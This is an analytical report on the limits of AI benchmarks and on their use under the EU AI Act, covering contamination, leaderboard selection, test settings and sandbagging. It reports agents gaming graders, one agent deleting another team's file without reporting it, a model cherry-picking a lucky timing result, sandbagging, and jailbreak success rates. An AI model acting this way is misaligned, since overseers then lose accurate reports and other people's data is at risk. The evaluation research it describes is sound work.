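The exam has 544 prompts in families of four closely related questions. One prompt shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers calculated three kinds of score:

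- **Single attempt:** how often one answer is correct.
- **Ceiling:** how often the model succeeds at least once in several tries.
- **Floor:** how often it succeeds every time, across repeated runs and the variants in a family.

The best five of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and 100% on the ceiling measure, but averaged 85.8% on the floor measure. Probability accounts for much of the drop. If a model has a 98% chance of answering correctly each time, and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 92% of the time. At 96% it does so 85% of the time, so a two-point difference on single attempts becomes a seven-point difference when all four answers have to be right. Across all 18 models, the gap between ceiling and floor ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

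The exam probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of a panel of five models got it wrong in four attempts, and they selected questions on which a failure would look absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in visual perception, so the problem is not limited to Google's questions.

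How reliability affects risk depends on the kind of harm. Someone using a model to break into a computer network can try many times and needs only one success, so the model's best performance matters most. A regulator worried about misuse should therefore find little reassurance in a model's unreliability. A hospital that lets a model manage prescriptions needs it to be right every time, so the model's worst performance matters most. An index built from average scores doesn't directly measure either the best or the worst performance.

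### Conduct

Capability scores also leave out how a model behaves while it works. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

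Among the 20 models, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, about five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two have nearly the same ECI. Rates also differed widely among Google's own models, with Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

Conduct may still be related to capability. Faisal notes that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make many of the most capable models. The two companies may train their models more carefully, or more capable models may have less need to cheat. The rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such cheating is a warning about how models may behave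 in more serious settings. Gray Swan's benchmark uses ordinary tasks, so that view still needs evidence from higher-stakes tasks.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A set of school arithmetic problems clearly measures the ability to solve school arithmetic problems. The claim that it also measures "mathematical reasoning" needs separate evidence. Researchers can check whether the questions cover the whole ability, whether the scores predict performance elsewhere, and whether the scores mainly reflect something else, such as reading skill.

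Whether a score is valid depends on what it is used for. The ECI's match with time horizons is good evidence that it tracks general progress, but little evidence that it measures danger, and the coverage of existing tests gives reason to doubt that it does. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used language models to compare 194,955 benchmark questions with the risks covered by the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. They argue that regulators depend on benchmarks that were not designed to measure those risks.

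A safety benchmark may mostly measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) calculated how closely safety benchmark scores follow general capability across dozens of models, and found that some rise as models become more capable while others do not. When a score does mostly follow capability, a better result may show only that a developer has built a stronger model. A regulator who combined such a score with a capability index would count capability twice.

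*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of safety tests, recommends that designers state what their tests can and cannot measure, report probabilities, and use established methods of risk management, and it provides a checklist for them. Basic documentation is often missing. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch AI had verified one of the eight benchmarks in its latest reviews, found flaws in three, and lacked enough information to judge the other four. Eight is a small sample, but a regulator could not have defended a threshold based on any of those last four.

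### From a high score to a high risk

A law that treats a high general score as a sign of high risk assumes that the score predicts dangerous skills, that those skills predict harm, and that safeguards and access do not change how models rank by risk.

The link between general scores and dangerous skills is fairly strong over long periods. Models have improved at maths, coding and hacking at the same time, and a model from 2023 is unlikely to match one from 2026 at any of them. The link is weaker among models released at about the same time, as the FrontierMath results show, and it can be absent for specialised biological tools. Developers do not rely on this link. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, assesses biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities separately.

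Whether a dangerous skill leads to harm depends on people and circumstances. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) analyses risk in terms of the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that enables it. A capability score covers only the last of these. For example, researchers at Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The danger depends partly on the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, so if Firefox shortened that delay, attackers would have less time to use the same skill.

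A less capable model can pose a greater risk if its safeguards are weaker. Gray Swan tests how often people can get past a model's safeguards and obtain help with chemical weapons. A single attempt had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 25% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 69% chance against Neon. Neon could therefore pose the greater risk even if Astra knew more chemistry, provided that Neon knew enough to be useful.

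Access matters even more when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. An open model can therefore be easier to misuse than the leading closed models even though it ranks below them, and a threshold that covered only the leaders would miss it.

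These weaknesses compound. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between general scores and dangerous skills, 0.8 between dangerous skills and potential harm, and 0.7 between potential harm and the harm that remains after safeguards and limits on access. If each quantity affects only the next, the correlation between the score and the remaining harm is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5. The score then explains only about a quarter of the variation in remaining harm, even though each link is fairly strong.

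A general score can serve as a first filter if it correlates with risk, because a high score only leads to closer evaluation. How well the filter works depends on the strength of that correlation. Suppose a regulator wants to find the riskiest 10% of models and examines the 30% with the highest scores. Choosing the same number of models at random would catch three in ten of the riskiest. If scores and risk both follow bell curves, the filter would catch about two-thirds of them with a correlation of 0.5 and about nine in ten with a correlation of 0.8.

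An index works better as a filter when the threshold is well below the leading models, because it then mostly separates old or small models from much stronger ones. If the threshold falls among the leaders, the result depends on differences of a few points, where the index is least informative. Lowering the threshold still does not help with specialised models such as biological tools, so a regulator would need a separate test to find those.

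## How contamination and tuning for tests distort scores

A high benchmark score normally means that a model can do what the benchmark tests, but the score can be inflated if the model was trained on the questions or near-copies of them, or if it exploited a flaw in the grading. Developers can also inflate scores by submitting the best of many versions or running the test under generous conditions. Scores can be too low if the conditions were strict or someone wanted a low score. Most of the evidence concerns inflation because developers currently gain from high scores, but a legal threshold would give some developers a reason to aim for low ones.

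### Leaked test items

Once a benchmark's questions and answers are public, other websites copy them, and they end up in the training data that developers gather from the web. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual translation benchmark, points out that researchers can sometimes detect this contamination afterwards but cannot undo it.

A developer can search its own training data for copies of test items. Outsiders rarely have the data, but they can check whether a model recites test items that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did this with four base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base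 recited part of the coding benchmark HumanEval in order, including the typing error "examble".

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
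| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. It is harsh, because a model might have solved some leaked problems anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.7%, a drop that reflects how much of the test leaked more than how well the model programs. But the method also ignores paraphrased items, so it misses some leaks. The 16.6-point drop therefore indicates how much of ERNIE's average is in doubt, and the true inflation could be smaller or larger. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish base versions of their leading models, so outsiders cannot run this test on them.

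### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after engineers checked the problems, and developers soon treated it as a standard measure of programming ability. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting the scores, and advised other developers to do the same.

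OpenAI gave two reasons, which affect scores in opposite directions. One was that many tests reject correct solutions. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests, for instance, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

The other reason was contamination, which raises scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem over 15 turns, while a judge model rated how much they revealed. All three (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the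 model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release history.

OpenAI's audit implies a rough limit on the score a model can reach without having seen the answers. About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are faulty, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a score of 93.9%. A model with that score fails about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 faulty ones. Some of these may just be very hard, and a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement, but remembering the published fixes probably helped.

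Anthropic looked for signs that its models had memorised solutions to SWE-bench problems, and found some. In one case, the model worked out its own solution and then reproduced the exact helper functions of the original fix. To estimate the effect on scores, Anthropic had an automated auditor compare every solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that the model had memorised it. Anthropic then removed the problems with suspected memorisation and rescored the models. At its main setting, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each of three SWE-bench variants, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. The original lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

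This conclusion is compatible with OpenAI's, because models trained on the same fixes may keep their order while all their scores rise. A leaderboard can therefore remain useful despite some contamination, since it depends mainly on the order. But a legal threshold depends on the score itself, so the same contamination could push a model over it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and software engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, while others covered so little that incomplete fixes could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. A law that named either benchmark would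 soon have needed amending.

### Rewritten and new tests

Researchers can also look for contamination by changing the questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K. A model that has memorised GSM8K rather than learned to solve such problems should do worse on GSM1k.

More recent studies also test models on altered versions of benchmark questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, so that they referred to the subject matter indirectly. Six models scored an average of 7.0 percentage points lower on the reworded questions, and 19.8 points lower in both law and ethics. MaxxBench makes small changes to 89 programming tasks, such as requiring file names in lower case. When *Benchleaking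 Is Accelerating* repeated the MaxxBench comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%.

These drops are hard to interpret because a changed question may be harder. Indirect wording takes more work to understand, and an extra requirement in a programming task adds another chance of error. Both models on MaxxBench lost a similar amount, which fits either explanation. Changes can also make a test easier. Anthropic rewrote 100 questions from CharXiv, a test on scientific charts, after finding most of the benchmark's questions and answers in its training data. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the new versions, which Anthropic took as evidence that memorisation had contributed little. Testing people on both versions would show whether the difficulty had changed.

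Another method hides part of a question, such as one of the answer options, and asks the model to fill it in. A model that supplies the exact text has probably seen it before. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* flagged an average of 72.5% of 513 MMLU questions per model this way, whereas a search for matching text found contamination in only 13.8% of them. Because these estimates differ so much, no single correction could remove the effect of contamination from a score. However, both methods found the same subjects to be worst affected.

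More direct evidence comes from models that reproduce hidden test rules missing from their instructions. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden tests check that each voice stays within a certain range, but the instructions give no ranges. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, the output included all four ranges. Harmony textbooks also give vocal ranges, so this example alone proves little. But K3.1 Pro mentioned hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An earlier audit found that K3.1 Pro kept following a hidden rule after researchers changed the task to contradict that rule. Terminal-Bench 4.0 carries 10% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index, so such contamination could affect a ranking in current use.

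### Training on close variants

A model can also get a misleadingly high score on a benchmark without having seen any of its questions. Developers may train it on similar problems, deliberately or because the web is full of them. The model then learns tricks for solving that kind of problem, and its score rises more than its general ability.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied contamination in Olmo 3, a small model whose developers publish all its training data. They searched the data for semantic duplicates, which are problems worded differently from a test item but with essentially the same solution. They found at least one for every problem in the coding benchmark MBPP and for 76% of the problems in another, CodeForces. Standard filters mostly look for matching text, and no single filter removed more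 than 6.5% of the duplicates.

The researchers split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form, into two halves. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of one half and tested it on both. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on each half, including the one left out of training. Accuracy on TrueDetective, another set of mystery puzzles, stayed flat, so the model had learned to solve MuSR puzzles without getting better at mysteries in general. Training on text that only resembled the puzzles had almost no effect.

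These gains came from concentrated training. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers mixed in 4 duplicates per 10,000 training items, their estimate of the natural rate. Accuracy on unseen MuSR puzzles still rose by 10 to 11 points. The comparison with TrueDetective is weaker than it looks because Olmo 3 scored only 28% on that test, barely better than guessing. A modest improvement may not show up on a test that a model cannot do at all. The effect also varied. On MBPP, training on reworded problems raised accuracy on the unseen half by 7 points.

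Practice is legitimate, and it benefits a company that wants a model to solve MuSR puzzles. The score becomes misleading when people treat it as evidence of general reasoning, as happens in a composite index. Keeping some of the questions secret does not solve the problem, because practice on the public half also raised scores on the secret half. A better check is to test the same ability with a different benchmark.

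### Choosing which version to submit

In April 2025, Meta advertised its new Llama 4 Maverick model with a high rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website that ranks models by user votes. The version that earned this rating was not the one people could download. Meta's announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version". Willison also quotes LMArena's complaint that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. The standard version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The gap in rank exaggerates the difference between the versions, because many models had nearly equal ratings. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site did not specifically forbid customised versions.

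Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that selective publication was common on the site. Developers could test several unreleased versions under code names, see the ratings privately and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

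Testing many versions raises the published rating even if all of them are equally good, because some get lucky votes. If each measured rating has a standard error σ, the best of N equal versions will on average exceed the true rating by about

- 0.6σ for 2 versions
- 1.5σ for 10 versions
- 2.0σ for 27 versions

A rating with a 95% interval of ±20 points has a standard error of about 10, so the highest-rated of 27 identical versions would gain about 20 points from luck. This gain would raise that version's expected win rate against an equally good rival from 50% to 53%, a small advantage for users but one that can move it up several places in a crowded ranking.

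Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of the Aya-Vision-8B model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. They also simulated the effect of private testing, but the paper reports inconsistent gains: about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

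LMArena, now called Arena, published a point-by-point reply. It objects that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much variation the researchers assumed between versions. It puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as new votes arrive. It adds that the intervals for the two identical copies overlap, so their ratings do not really differ. This is correct, but it does not rebut the main criticism, since picking the luckier of two equal results is how selection inflates a rating. Arena also says that any developer may test several versions and that it has published this policy since March 2024.

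New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the advantage a developer gets by picking the version whose style voters like best. Arena considers this selection legitimate because it helps developers find their best models. That is reasonable for a ranking of user preference, but it makes the rating a less suitable measure of capability, because a model can become more likeable without becoming more capable.

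Developers can also train on the questions that Arena users ask. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training data from 0% to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, an automated test with similar questions. Arena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers, among others, according to its *FAQ*.

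Arena has since tightened its rules. Under an earlier LMArena policy, if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the rating was provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Under the April 2026 rules, Arena marks every rating from anonymous testing as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. For early releases on its own site, Arena requires written confirmation that the tested model is identical to the one the developer will publish. Developers may still test several versions without publishing all the results. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on the number of versions, such as three at a time, and for the publication of every result.

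### Test settings and cheating

The same model can score differently depending on the time limit, the number of attempts and the software that connects it to the test. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% under the standard rules. When Anthropic used a version with corrected tasks and raised the time limit to four hours, roughly four times the original, the score rose to 92.1%. With the same changes, GPT-5.4's score rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. Scores under the short limit depend partly on how fast a developer's servers run, but the long limit allows more time than some users would. A law that set a threshold at 90% would therefore have to specify the time limit too.

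Test settings are easy to see if the developer publishes them, and independent evaluators can run all models under the same conditions. But evaluators also change their methods. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI significantly upgraded its testing software in February 2026, so the same model may score differently when tested before and after that date.

Models can also exploit the way a test is graded. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, Mythos Preview had to build a program to forecast values in a data series. It found the test set that the grader would use and trained the program on it. In another task, which rewarded fast code, it moved the computation outside the part that the grader timed. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before. It excluded the affected runs, and people checked all the highest-scoring runs.

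During other work at the company, the model also picked out a lucky result. Asked to make a program faster, it ran about 160 further experiments, mostly rerunning the same code in the hope of a better time. Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded an unusually fast run of 7.473 as its new best. A reviewer who sees only the final number cannot detect this, so evaluators also need records of what the model did. More capable models may find subtler tricks, which would make such checks more expensive.

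### How inflated scores affect an index

Combining benchmarks reduces these errors but does not remove them. If two of ten equally weighted benchmarks are inflated by 15 points, the average rises by 2 × 15 / 10 = 3 points. Among the four base models in the table above, a 3-point gain would have moved DeepSeek-V4-Flash from last place to second.

In an index based on item response theory (IRT), such as the ECI, the effect of inflated scores depends on how many benchmarks still separate the leading models. Suppose a model takes ten benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1 per ECI point, and would score 50% on each without contamination or tuning. If two of the scores are inflated to 65%, the least-squares fit combines them with the eight accurate scores, and the model's estimated capability rises by about 1.2 ECI points.

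If eight of the benchmarks are almost saturated, with the model at 97%, and only two still have it at 50%, inflating those two to 65% raises the model's estimated capability by about 6 points. The saturated benchmarks do little to limit the increase, because a model that is 6 points more capable would score only slightly higher on them. Six points is more than five months of progress at the recent rate, and three times GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in Lee's comparison. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models were all within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly 5 ECI points.

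The real index has 59 benchmarks and now uses a different statistical method, so the exact numbers would differ, but the second example is realistic. Anthropic reports that most benchmarks in its own version of the index are too easy for Mythos Preview, and that few remain near its level. Few models do well on the hardest benchmarks yet, and Ho and colleagues think the difficulty of these benchmarks is probably overestimated. A leak of the newest and hardest questions would therefore distort the index most, while a leak of a saturated test such as GSM8K would hardly change the ranking of the top models.

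Contamination could also distort an index's trend. If each generation of models is trained on more of the test material than the last, scores rise faster than ability. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the recent progress on reasoning benchmarks, though they have not measured how much.

### Scoring low on purpose

A legal threshold reverses the developer's incentive to score high. If an index value of 165 brought expensive duties, a company with a model at 166 would benefit from scoring two points lower. It could do this without lying by submitting a weaker version, limiting the model's reasoning time or choosing the stricter of two accepted test settings. In the second IRT example, reducing just the two informative scores from 50% to 35% would lower the model's estimated capability by more than 5 points.

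Carmakers have faced a similar incentive, and Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that turned on the full pollution controls only when it recognised an emissions test. An AI developer could likewise train a model to do badly on questions that look like part of a capability test, and the model's ordinary users would not notice.

Language models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. In experiments, they have done worse on chosen tests when researchers told or trained them to, while still doing well on others. Developers also check whether models do this unprompted. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview covers possible sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests and, separately, whether the model recognises tests without saying so. No known AI statute uses a composite score as a trigger, so companies have had little legal reason to lower one. The absence of known cases is therefore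 weak evidence that they would not do so if a statute gave them a reason.

The usual checks for contamination do not catch sandbagging. They expose a model that has memorised the answers because it does worse on new questions, but a model that is holding back can do badly on old and new questions alike. Evaluators can instead look for inconsistencies, such as a model failing easy questions but solving hard ones, or scoring much lower on one benchmark than its other results predict. They can also train the model further on the task and see whether its score jumps after very few examples. All of these signs can have innocent explanations. Claude models, for example, do worse than predicted on image benchmarks, and nobody takes that as sandbagging.

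The incentives to score high for customers and low for regulators can partly cancel out. A company that tells customers its model is the best programmer on the market will find it hard to tell a regulator that the model is mediocre if both claims have to rest on the same tests. A rule could require developers to report the highest score they have published or measured anywhere. That would discourage deliberately low scores, but it would also discourage companies from testing thoroughly. High scores on tests of dangerous skills attract few ordinary customers, so a developer facing a threshold on those tests would have reasons to score low and almost none to score high.

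### Defences and their costs

The most obvious defence is to keep the questions secret. *M-GATE* keeps its test set private and publishes only the ranking and sample questions. This stops the test questions from spreading across the web, but it also stops outsiders from repeating the test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of private evaluators, warns of the risks of hiding parts of an evaluation. The questions are also not entirely secret from the companies, because a model usually runs on its developer's servers and the developer receives every question that evaluators send it. Singh and colleagues note that companies which connect their own models to Arena can collect all the questions users put to those models.

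New questions avoid leaks for a while. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) generated new problems automatically and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess missing parts. All three guessed correctly much less often than on existing benchmarks. But each new set differs slightly in difficulty, so an equally capable model could fall below the threshold if this year's questions are harder than last year's. Examiners solve this by repeating some old questions, but those are the most likely to have leaked.

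When independent evaluators run the tests, developers cannot choose the settings or the model version. Evaluators can test the model that customers use and repeat the test after release. They need access and money, and they become dependent on the companies they rank if those companies fund them. They are also poorly placed to find contamination in closed models, because only the developer can search the training data of most leading models. Anthropic could search its own training data for CharXiv questions, and Spiesberger and colleagues could search Olmo 3's because its developers publish it.

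Secrecy also makes it harder to challenge a result. OpenAI's engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro by reading the problem descriptions, the reference solutions and the tests. If a regulator classified a model using a secret test in which 30% of the tasks were broken, the company could suspect the fault but could not prove it. A court could let the company's experts inspect the questions in confidence, as courts do with trade secrets. But each inspection would show the questions to more people, including people who work for a company with a reason to train its model on them or to make it fail them. The regulator would then have to replace the inspected questions, which would make every appeal expensive.

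## How the EU AI Act uses benchmarks to classify models

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. Regulators can use benchmarks to decide which models belong in this class, but so far benchmark results matter mainly when a provider argues that its model is less capable than expected for the compute used to train it.

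### From definition to duty

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Regulators assess these capabilities with technical tools that include benchmarks. The second condition is that the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts.

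The first route requires criteria for which benchmarks count and what score is high enough, and nobody has set them. Classification relies on training compute instead. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change the thresholds and add benchmarks when technological progress makes this necessary. It does so through delegated acts, which are rules that take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

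The "strong predictors" standard in Recital 111 would apply to any benchmark the Commission added. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles, so a provider could cite this one to challenge a poorly chosen benchmark.

For the second route, the Commission uses the criteria in *Annex XIII*, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. The annex has no weights or minimum scores, so a benchmark result is one piece of evidence among many. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this route exists for models that may pose systemic risks despite falling below the compute threshold. It covers only general-purpose models, so a specialised protein-design tool would not qualify.

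The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the extra duties apply from the moment a model meets either condition. But until a delegated act adds benchmarks, only compute can trigger the duty to notify the Commission. A model that matches the most capable models but was trained with less than 10²⁵ operations therefore meets the first condition, but its provider has no official score to check it against and no duty to notify the Commission.

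### Contesting the compute presumption

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that its model will reach it. Developers plan their computing months ahead, so the deadline can fall before training finishes. In the same notification, the provider can still argue that the model will not have high-impact capabilities.

The European Commission expects the provider to support this argument with benchmark results, or with forecasts if the model does not exist yet. Providers can make these forecasts by testing smaller models and extrapolating. The Commission also advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture and the tools it will use. It then considers whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, taking into account its scores and how far its compute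 exceeds the threshold.

The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. If the Commission intends to reject them, the provider can see the draft decision and respond. The extra duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

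This procedure gives providers a legal reason to report low scores. Forecasts are especially hard to check because the model has not been built yet. The Commission can reverse its decision if the information proves misleading, but by then the provider may have gone months without the extra duties.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also do not specify which benchmarks carry the most weight. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that benchmarks saturate and change too quickly to offer legal certainty on their own. It supports compute as the main measure for now, with an optional capability assessment. The existing procedure for systemic risk works roughly this way, since a provider whose model meets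 the compute threshold can use benchmark results to contest the classification.

### Developments up to late 2026

The Commission has considered changing the compute threshold for more than a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief member states that September, and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note that prioritized reviewing the compute threshold that year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

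The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amending law, lists 11 changes, none of them to Article 51. There is no known delegated act adding a benchmark, and no confirmed designation under Annex XIII. More than two years after the Act entered into force, Article 51 still refers to benchmarks without setting a threshold score.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had new powers to enforce the rules: it can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size can check some results, but it will depend on providers and outside evaluators for most.

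### Benchmarks in the Code of Practice

Providers of models in the systemic-risk class can meet their duties by following a voluntary code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out its safety rules in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. These rules give benchmarks a second legal use, though they do not determine which models belong in the class.

Providers who sign the Code must have independent evaluators assess their models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes two exceptions: the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts, or the model is as safe as one that has already passed. Comparable benchmark performance is part of the evidence for the second exception, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, so a benchmark result can help a provider avoid an outside evaluation. However,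 two models with similar scores can still behave very differently, as Gray Swan's cheating rates showed.

The Code also requires evaluators to bring out a model's full abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists adjustments such as giving the model more computing time, better tools or further training. But providers keep wide discretion over methods. In *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, GovAI warns that differences in methods, baselines and reporting make biological risk evaluations hard to compare. Official technical standards could reduce these differences, but the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models as of October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

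### A proposal for a capability score

The most detailed suggestion for filling the gap in Article 51 comes from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Between September 2024 and June 2025, it worked with a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six studies on how to apply the Act to general-purpose models. One of these, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), suggests combining several benchmarks into one score and comparing that score with a reference model's. The editors stress that this external study does not represent the Commission's position.

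They propose six benchmarks:

- **MMLU-Pro:** multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each.
- **GPQA Diamond:** science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes.
- **MATH level 5:** the hardest of five levels in a set of maths problems.
- **HumanEval:** short programming problems.
- **SWE-bench Verified:** a subset of 50 of its 500 software problems.
- **MLE-bench:** a reduced set of machine-learning engineering tasks.

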